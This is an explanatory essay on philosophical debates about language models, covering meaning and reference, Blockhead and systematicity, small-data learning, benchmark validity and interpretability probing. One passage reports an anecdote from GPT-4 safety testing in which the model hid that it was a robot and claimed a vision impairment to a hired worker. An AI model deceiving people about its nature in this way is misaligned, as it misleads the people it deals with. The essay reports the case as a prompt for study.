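# Millière and Buckner's "A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models" and the writing that followed the 2023 Philosophy of Deep Learning conference

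## The March 2023 conference and the dispute over meaning without senses

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is a two-part survey by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. They apply old arguments about minds, meaning and machines to systems such as GPT-4, and ask which of those arguments experiments could help to settle. Part I (January 2024) is mainly about whether language models do more than look up stored text, and Part II (May 2024) is about examining their internal workings. In 2026 Millière and Buckner replaced both parts with a rewritten journal article, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. One dispute they survey is whether the word "apple" can be about apples when a model trained only on text uses it, since the model has never seen, touched or eaten one.

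A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights. It processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. (In Millière and Buckner's example, GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".) The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. It then uses the vectors to compute P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given those so far. In pretraining, the network predicts tokens in up to trillions of words of text from websites, books and code. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The pretrained model continues text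 fluently but has no built-in tendency to be truthful or useful, so developers usually train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt by norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model's weights toward answers that the second model scores highly.

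Ned Block and David Chalmers of New York University and Millière, then at Columbia, organised a conference called *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* for 25 and 26 March 2023, with a public debate the evening before. The programme gave the philosophy of cognitive science priority over AI ethics and safety. Buckner, Rosa Cao, Nicholas Shea, Millière and Grace Lindsay gave the main lectures. Two symposia covered representation in neural networks and the abilities of language models, and a panel discussed what deep learning and cognitive science could contribute to each other.

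The conference site, New York University's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* (2023), has abstracts and recordings but lists no proceedings, so readers have to look for published versions of the talks one by one. Nuhu Osman Attah's "Do Language Models Lack Communicative Intentions?" appeared under the same title in the journal *Synthese* in 2025. Jacqueline Harding's talk proposed three tests for saying that part of a network represents something, and Harding's 2023 paper on "operationalising representation" takes up the same project. Will Merrill's poster shared its title with a paper that Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had already published in 2022.

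The debate's question was "Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?" The programme lists Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning on the yes side, and Ellie Pavlick, Chalmers and Gary Lupyan on the no side. It doesn't give their arguments, but several of them had published on the question. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers quotes Browning and LeCun's 2022 claim that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words", and Lake and Gregory Murphy's claim that word meaning "must be grounded in perception and action". For the other side, he cites work by Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text arrange colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images.

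### Thinking without ever having sensed

Chalmers had delivered his paper as a lecture on 6 January 2023, eleven weeks before the debate. He states the opposing argument in two premises: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses. He mainly disputes the second, which he states more precisely as the claim that every possible thinker who thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. He counts any one of outside input, sensory experience or picture-like representation as sensing, which makes the claim harder for him to refute.

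Chalmers argues against it by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any of the three, yet judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. The obvious defeater would be a discovery that thinking has a hidden essence involving the senses. He considers several candidates for this essence (concepts made of sensory material, and thought constituted by the environment, the body or action). For each, he finds decent evidence that some thought works that way, but ruling out the pure thinker would take evidence that all thought does.

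A pure thinker still could not fully grasp "red", and it arguably could not think of Barack Obama, because it would have no causal connection to him. If it had text to read, it could pick up the name "Obama" much as people pick up names from newspapers, because the name's use goes back in part to the man, but it still could not fully grasp "red".

Chalmers acknowledges that this result is modest. He removes one reason for denying that language models can think, but he gives no reason to believe that they do. An opponent can also reject the inference from conceivable to possible. But the paper narrows the dispute. If Chalmers concedes that understanding "red" requires senses, and his opponents concede that understanding "two" does not, they still have to settle how much of the vocabulary resembles each word.

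Performance will not settle whether meaning needs perception. Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 scored about the same on most standardized exams, and he expects senses to add little to text tasks once both kinds of model have the same information. Someone who thinks that meaning needs perception can accept both points and say that the scores measure something else.

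### The dictionary and the octopus

The worry behind the debate goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words stand for. Harnad was criticizing older AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that replacing symbols with vectors does not solve the problem.

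Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known modern version of this argument in 2020. They separate form, the observable marks of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate. A language model trains on form alone, so on their view it cannot learn meaning. They imagine a superintelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing except to the castaway who reads them.

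Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The claim about meaning is unaffected, since it never depended on the prediction.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking a model's words to images connects one representation to another and leaves open how either comes to be about anything. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. They grant that such recordings carry far more information than text does, and the network's words would have every link to sights and movements that one could want. But the network would still only be predicting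 records of other people's dealings with the world.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" lists five things that writers have meant by "grounding": links from representations to the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a partner's understanding in conversation, and to a store of facts. Only links to the world, called referential grounding, solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

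### Meaning from relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to the sceptics in 2022 by denying that meaning lies chiefly in reference. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. On their view, which builds on conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning comes from its place in a web of related concepts. Text contains much evidence about that web, and a model could capture it in the distances and angles between its vectors.

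In Part I, Millière and Buckner divide semantic competence, the ability to use and interpret meanings, into an inferential side (defining, paraphrasing, drawing conclusions) and a referential side (recognising a chair, fetching a hammer). Language models do well at much of the inferential side. The vectors of even older, simpler networks correlate with human ratings of how concepts relate. At the conference, Anders Søgaard presented evidence that the vector spaces of three language models converge on the same shape as those of computer vision models.

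However, an old result in philosophy shows that some structure-preserving map can be found between almost any two sets of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to argue that a map alone cannot make one set *about* the other. Many coherent webs of words are possible, and something other than coherence has to select the one that fits our world. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a likely exception for words like "and" and "or", whose relations to other expressions may be all the meaning they have. The theory itself also raises a difficulty for text-only models. Millière and Buckner note in the 2026 article that Ned Block's version placed the web between sensory input and behaviour, and such models have neither in any straightforward sense.

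### Whom a model's "Peano" names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) address reference directly in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence is that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which is false because Gödel proved it. When Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the one substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same sentence, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

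Experience and knowledge cannot explain the difference, because Luke has almost none of either. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen attribute it to history, since Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" traces back to Peano. A language model trained on Luke's sentence is also trained on a string with that history. Bender and Koller's premise that models get only form is therefore misleading, because the forms have a history of being used to refer to things, whether or not the model has access to that history.

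Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's *words* refer. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them, and they leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant way.

Kripke's own account causes trouble here. He required that someone who picks up a name intend, in doing so, to refer to whatever the person who passed it on was referring to. This rules out a person who hears "Peano" from us and gives the name to a goldfish, and so no longer uses it as we do. Luke meets the condition easily. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that one can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing of its nature, so showing that reference is possible without such knowledge does not show that it is possible without intention.

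Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this. They reject the requirement that speakers intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, since Luke would then be talking about Gödel. They find it more plausible that speakers must at least implicitly intend to follow their community's use, which children do. They leave open whether language models meet this requirement. They close with the example of Izzy, raised from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, whose word "Peano" surely refers. But Izzy is human, and nobody doubts that he can form intentions. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but it has no bearing on Kripke's condition.

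Gary Ostertag made the missing intention the basis of a published reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Millière and Buckner report two ways of meeting it:

- Steffen Koch argues that design can stand in for intention. Developers build a model to reproduce the patterns of its training text, which keeps its "Peano" in step with ours, and keeping names in step was the purpose of Kripke's condition.
- Jessica Pepp drops the condition. People sometimes refer involuntarily, and children use names competently at an early age, so mechanical repetition may be enough to pass a name along.

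Koch's answer works best when a name is used as it was in training. If a user tells a model that "Peano" is now the goldfish, the model will use the name that way, and its training on the mathematician no longer explains what the name refers to. Pepp's answer has a different problem. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a tape recorder's "Peano" refers too, and we learn little about language models in particular by concluding that their names refer.

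Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald come close to accepting that consequence. On the view they call bibliotechnism, a model resembles a library in that its output derives its meaning from the human writing that went into it. They then raise the problem that models seem able to coin names. Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters and names a turret "Marrowgate". No earlier use of "Marrowgate" refers to that turret, so the name has no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name a turret, if ascribing them gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind without full-blown beliefs about it.

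The inherited-reference view handles "Peano" well if one relaxes Kripke's condition, but it handles "Marrowgate" poorly unless one credits the model with something like a mind. That is a large addition to a theory that was attractive because it required so little of the speaker. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related complaint that inheritance explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but leaves the rest underdescribed.

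### What fine-tuning might add

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that what a representation is about depends on its function, and that language models perform purely linguistic tasks, for which only the properties of the word "skin" matter and not those of skin itself. At the conference, Butlin said he was less confident in the argument, partly because training on human feedback makes a model's function less clear.

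Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive argument on that kind of training. They accept that a model's causal link to the world runs through people, just as most people know of enriched uranium only through others. But they argue that a representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires a function it can fail to perform. A model trained only to predict tokens fails when it predicts the wrong token, whatever is true outside the text. Once people rank its answers for honesty, success depends on how things are in the world. The model then acquires the function of producing true statements, and when it produces a false one it misrepresents the world. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can set such a standard for as long as the exchange lasts.

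If they are right, both sides of the 2023 debate were wrong to focus on senses and bodies, since neither is necessary or sufficient for reference. The weak point is the word "honesty". Raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so the same training can also be described as giving the model the function of producing what raters accept. Raters may also never have ranked an answer about Peano, and a general function of answering truthfully does not, without further argument, establish what one particular name refers to.

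### Where Millière and Buckner come down

In Part I, Millière and Buckner set aside the word "understanding" as too contested to be useful. They credit language models with substantial inferential competence and call referential competence "more controversial". They are sympathetic to the idea that models inherit reference from a linguistic community, but warn against making membership of that community trivial. They ask for experiments on whether models can meet Putnam's and Kripke's conditions.

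Millière and Buckner are more doubtful that language models have communicative intentions. A model will play an ornithologist in one session and a conspiracy theorist who denies that birds exist in the next, which is hard to reconcile with stable intentions of its own. If it writes "She left the company in a strong position", there may be no fact about whether it meant that the company or the woman was in a strong position. They contrast this with an anecdote from OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4, in which a hired worker asked the model whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then claimed to have a vision impairment. They treat the case as suggestive and call for controlled studies.

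The 2026 article is more reserved about which theory of meaning to adopt. Millière and Buckner argue that the answer depends on one's metasemantics, the account of what makes words mean what they do, and they do not choose among the candidates. They also raise a difficulty that the earlier debate mostly overlooked. Inherited reference depends on a model producing the same words as its human sources, but tokens do not map neatly onto words. They consider the indirect causal link through the training text "arguably" established. They separate this from the question of whether training also gives a model's internal states the function of representing the world, which requires examining the network's internal workings.

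## Part I, January 2024: are language models more than lookup tables?

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could converse like a person but had no intelligence. A large team of researchers would spend years writing a good reply to everything a judge might type, and the machine would look up the stored reply to each input. Philosophers now call it Blockhead, and most agree that it isn't intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

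In Part I, Millière and Buckner ask whether GPT-4 is a Blockhead. The suspicion is reasonable, because its training text includes many questions with their answers. Neural networks can also memorise on a huge scale. They have learned the labels of millions of examples even when researchers assigned those labels at random, which left no rule to find.

Millière and Buckner therefore make Blockhead their null hypothesis, the default that evidence has to overturn. They borrow the method from comparative psychology. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should explain an animal's behaviour by something simple, such as a reflex or conditioning, until the evidence rules that out. For a language model, the simple explanation is memory lookup. Evidence against it would be success on inputs that weren't in the training text, backed by findings about how the model processes them.

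The literal version of the hypothesis is false. Millière and Buckner report in the 2026 article that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. Rejecting the literal version doesn't settle much, because Blockhead is an extreme hypothesis. A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, meaning they do well on inputs similar to their training examples and fail on less similar ones. This sceptic can point to cases where a trivial change of wording makes performance collapse. Interpolation is much harder to rule out than lookup, because whether a model is interpolating depends heavily on what counts as similar.

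Buckner would not be troubled to find that language models work by recombining what they have seen. NYU Abu Dhabi's 2024 notice for a talk on his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* describes deep learning as realising ideas about the mind from philosophers such as John Locke, David Hume and William James. Part I draws on the same empiricist tradition, in which sufficiently flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence, and even of creativity and rational decision-making. An empiricist and a sceptic could therefore agree that a model recombines old material and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Experiments can show them how far the recombination extends.

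### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model can't have some capacity because it merely does statistics, or linear algebra, or next-token prediction. Some critics think this argument makes experiments unnecessary. But a piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of firing neurons. The critics would have to show that no system of that kind can have the capacity, however its parts are organised.

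Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that models have the capacity, because the hammers-and-strings description also fits a piano that is too out of tune to produce harmony.

In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner trace the fallacy to two mistakes. The first is to forget that developers train models further after pretraining, for purposes other than predicting text. The second is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but that doesn't explain how an eye works.

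Some arguments from a model's design are good. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cannot solve certain problems unless someone changes its architecture or the way it runs. Some apparently surprising abilities also have ordinary explanations. For example, a model that suggests plausible chess moves may have been trained on thousands of games.

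The Blockhead objection doesn't commit the fallacy either, because "it only looks up answers" describes how a system gets its answers, unlike "it only predicts tokens," which names a task that many different procedures could carry out.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument against neural networks as models of the mind in 1988. They began from two features of human thought, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Systematicity means that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". The usual explanation for both is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

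A classical symbolic system is systematic almost automatically. It might store "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), with separate symbols for the relation and each person, so it can build I(b, a, c) from the same symbols. A neural network stores the sentence as a pattern of activity across many units, and nothing guarantees that the pattern has a separable part for Ann.

The dilemma is therefore that neural networks either fail to show productivity and systematicity or succeed by implementing a classical symbolic system. In the second case, the symbolic system explains the success, and the network is only the hardware. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that researchers can test the first case, which predicts that networks should do worse than people on tasks that require recombining familiar parts.

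Good scores on such tasks would leave part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge unanswered. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries would handle this language perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences rather than only three of them, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also reads them as making a claim about the structure of mental representations.

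### Learning to "jump twice"

Testing the first horn requires knowing exactly what data a network was trained on, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers therefore train small networks from scratch on artificial data. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced one such dataset, SCAN, which has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct sequence for "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP.

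In the hardest test, the network was trained on "jump" by itself and on all the commands that used only other verbs, such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". It then had to carry out "jump twice" and every other longer command containing "jump". The best network got 1.2% of these right, although a person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" would find them easy.

| What the network saw in training | What the test contained | Best accuracy |
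|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only on its own | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks depended on seeing an action in many combinations. Commands like "walk left" also require turning left, so that action appeared in other combinations in the training data, while JUMP did not. When Lake and Baroni added 32 different longer commands with "jump" to the training data, accuracy rose to 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples where a system applying a rule would need one. Their successes were also inconsistent. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and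 turn left".

Those were recurrent networks, an older design that processes one word at a time. In 2024, Millière and Buckner reported that many transformers had achieved good to perfect scores on SCAN and similar tests. Researchers achieved these scores by adjusting the architecture or adding specially constructed training examples.

### A benchmark's notation

Some of the worst failures were partly due to the tests themselves. COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical notation. A network might see "Noah ate the cake on the plate" in training and "The cake on the plate burned" in the test, where the phrase has moved from object to subject. Published models scored roughly zero on such sentences.

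Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, found that much of the trouble came from the notation. COGS numbers each thing by its word's position in the sentence, and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected string. Swapping the numbers consistently would not change the formula's meaning, but a network that never saw the number 48 in training will struggle to write it. Just deleting a redundant "x _" before each number raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences that used a newly learned name as an object.

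Deeply nested sentences ("Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that...") had the same problem, because their length requires high numbers. When Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which exposed the network to high numbers but not to deeper nesting, most of the failure disappeared.

Performance on the cake sentences was harder to improve. Moving some objects to the front of the sentence and scattering "um" through the text raised a transformer's score from 0 to 20.5%. Adding sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", with the modifier marked as it is in "the cake on the plate", raised it to 82.7%. But these added sentences also help by showing the network that subjects can have modifiers. A learner that has seen modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them.

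Wu and colleagues then built a revised benchmark, ReCOGS, which assigns the numbers at random and accepts any consistent renumbering. On the cake sentences, transformers averaged 4.5% and an older recurrent design averaged 13.4%. The original notation explains why the scores had been zero, but recombination remained hard for these networks with the revised notation.

### Training on 100,000 small languages

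Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead. They trained a small standard transformer on 100,000 generated tasks, each with its own miniature language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The network receives up to 14 worked examples and a new phrase, and has to produce the right circles. Because "fep" means something else in the next task, the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to learn how to work them out from the examples. This is why the method is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

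Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, using a language kept out of the training data. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On phrases that needed longer outputs than any of the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. Both made some of the same mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. These shared mistakes are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in the training data at about the rate people made them.

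The method also worked on SCAN's "jump" commands, where it cut a transformer's error rate from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and COGS's new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that it doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalization it hasn't practised, but they say that they "successfully address" Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

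Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They tested the version of the network trained without the human-like errors, which should have been the most systematic. They wrote 100 new phrases in the language Lake and Baroni had given to people, and varied which word went with which colour. The network was right under every assignment for 51 phrases and wrong under every assignment for 25. Accuracy also depended on the colours themselves. On one phrase it was 62% when the test colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

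Goodale and Mascarenhas's most telling result is that the network could learn a word for "repeat three times", but not for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which just means leaving the circle as it is. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. But when they trained a new network without any operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either, even though four is within that range. They didn't test people on these items, but it is hard to believe that someone who had grasped "three times" and "five times" would fail to learn "four times".

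Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, raise a worry closer to Blockhead. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network during training. Ignoring which word names which operation, 179 of them use a combination of operations that also occurs in the training languages. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and used the examples to work out which word names which operation. This doesn't undermine the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had excluded the language used in that comparison from training under any relabelling. Woydt and colleagues also found a language in which the network confused "twice" with "thrice" and got only 41% of answers right. But they appear to have used the version trained on human-like errors, which should be expected to give some wrong answers.

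In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner say that the dispute depends on whether the goal is to model an idealised symbolic system, whose competence is guaranteed, or people, whose performance is uneven. The network's failure to learn "repeat once" looks bad by either standard. The more modest conclusion of Part I, that a network may not need built-in rules to do a good deal of recombining, still stands. But the evidence for it is about what small transformers can learn, and it bears only indirectly on large language models.

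Where networks do succeed, they may do so only by implementing a classical system, which is the dilemma's second horn. Millière and Buckner suggest that a network might instead combine meanings using vectors that vary continuously, without a classical system's separate symbols. What it learned about one word would then carry over to words with nearby vectors, a flexibility that classical systems have struggled to match. Test scores can't distinguish such a network from one that implements a classical system, so researchers have to study networks' internal workings to tell them apart.

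### How much text a learner needs

A lookup table becomes more useful as it stores more text, so testing whether a model can learn grammar from little text helps show whether it is more than a lookup table. The result also bears on an older dispute about how children learn language. In 1957 Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and argued that a statistical model could rate it as remote from English as the same words in reverse.

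Millière and Buckner separate two claims that grew out of this tradition. The strong claim is that no amount of text could teach grammar to a learner without built-in grammatical knowledge. The weaker claim, known as the poverty of the stimulus, starts from the fact that the language children actually encounter fits many possible grammars, and the correct one isn't obviously the simplest. Yet children learn the correct grammar without explicit correction, and without making the errors that the wrong grammars would produce. The conclusion is that children must be born with constraints specific to language.

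Language models have seriously weakened the strong claim. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is", but modern models reliably favour "are" in tests of this kind. Models trained only on text in which the subject and verb are adjacent can still make them agree when many words separate them. Looking up stored strings would not produce that result. The linguist Steven Piantadosi concludes that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". This goes too far, because most of these models were trained on vastly more language than any child hears.

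*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as people do. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tries to close that gap by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter track. The first round drew more than 30 submissions. According to Millière and Buckner, the winners scored higher on a standard test of syntax than models trained on trillions of words. Presenting easier material first, a plausible idea from child development, mostly failed.

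*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the contest aims to find more efficient training methods and to make results about models more applicable to humans. These aims can conflict. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on computation. In the 2025 round, the model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in blanked-out words, which were chosen adaptively during training. In the first round, some strong entries learned by imitating an already trained network. Children don't learn in either of these ways. The 2025 round ranked human-likeness separately from scores on language tasks.

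A high score in this contest shows that *some* learner without built-in grammar can learn grammar from a modest amount of text. That weakens the inference from limited input to innate grammar, but it doesn't show that children learn the same way. A final score also doesn't measure whether the model, while learning, avoided the errors that children never make. Controlled experiments can test the learning process more directly, for instance by removing a construction from the training text and checking whether a small model still learns it from indirect evidence. Millière and Buckner also point to work that trains models on realistic speech, or on video from a camera worn on a child's head. If such a model generalised in the constrained way that children do, they argue, the weaker claim would also become considerably harder to defend.

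## Part II, May 2024: looking inside language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from test scores. Millière and Buckner begin Part II by explaining why scores alone can't establish what a model can do. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models soon beat the human score on a new benchmark but still make obvious mistakes at what it was meant to measure, partly because developers compete for the top score and tune their models to the test.

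Another part is contamination, when test questions and their answers end up in the training text. GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces when they were too old or too recent to be in its training data. Searching the training text for exact copies won't catch paraphrases. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. Familiar wording therefore accounts for some of the score, possibly more than the drop suggests, since a reworded question can still resemble one in the training text.

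A test with no leaked questions can still lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to. Psychologists validate their tests on people, and those tests rely on assumptions about how people arrive at their answers.

### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

The example in Part II is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a classic test, a child hears about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has to say what that person thinks is inside. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such stories. For a later version of the study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, to rule out memorised answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of these tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large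 language models* (2025).

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details of the stories and reversed the results. If the bag is transparent, for example, the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. (Millière and Buckner say the altered stories still require inferring a false belief, but this one doesn't.) GPT-3.5 passed the original stories but often missed this kind of change. A model that had only learned that such stories end in a mistake would fail this way. Ullman argues that outlying failures should count for more than a high average.

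*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes what appears to be Kosinski's reply, that Ullman altered only two of the forty tasks. That is a fair complaint about sample size, but it doesn't explain why the models failed. To find out why, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They concluded that models often miss common-sense inferences, such as that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This conclusion gives the models' defenders only limited help, because knowing that people recognise what they see is arguably part of having a theory of mind.

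Millière and Buckner think that even success on harder variations wouldn't settle whether a model has a theory of mind. Psychologists have other reasons to credit people with one, including that it appears early in childhood and is separable from general intelligence. A model might give the same answers by interpolating between stories in its training text, so researchers need to know how it produced them.

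### Failures that don't show inability

Sceptics use the distinction between performance and competence to discount a model's successes. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the distinction should also apply to failures, as it does when a student knows the material but panics in the exam. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions.

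A test sometimes requires a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar: asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and checking which one it assigns the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgments about sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about false-belief tests, where a model without further training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability.

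Comparisons with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a network that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before answering. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes the network favoured "jars", and after more passes with the same weights it favoured "glow sticks".

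These cases are convincing because someone changed the conditions and the failure went away. Without such a check, a defender could explain away any failure. Part II gives a similar warning about linguistics, where researchers have often blamed people's grammatical errors on memory or attention without independent evidence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that if human errors reveal more about competence than linguists usually assume, researchers comparing models with people should count human errors too, under matched conditions.

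Failures are harder to interpret in recent models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They developed these from newly written questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. By Millière and Rathkopf's definition, these models seem competent at nearly everything in the exam, unless some correct answers were lucky guesses, but under Ullman's rule about outlying failures, their errors would count against them.

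### What it takes to represent a plural

To complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to be sensitive to the subject being plural. Following Jacqueline Harding, Millière and Buckner set three conditions in Part II for a pattern of activations inside the model to represent whether the subject is singular or plural. The pattern must carry this information, the model must use it, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

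Researchers test the first condition with a probe. They run the model on sentences whose subjects they have labelled singular or plural, record the activations in one layer, and train a simple classifier to recover the label. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, if someone threw block letters into a pond, good enough instruments might make it possible to work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

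To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. A linear probe reads number off a single direction in the space of activations. Call the activations h and the direction w, scaled to length one. Then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

removes whatever h contained along that direction, and leaves the rest alone. A second probe may find traces of number along another direction, so researchers remove that too and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. This method is called iterative nullspace projection. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was probably using the information. Karim Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number information did impair agreement.

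Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations for grammatical number, and the model's subject-verb agreement improved. An improvement is more persuasive than a decline, because almost any damage can make a network worse.

The possibility of error is harder to test. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe classifies the activations as "plural". Researchers can shift those activations toward "singular" without changing anything else. If the verb then comes out singular, the mistake came from an internal state with the wrong value.

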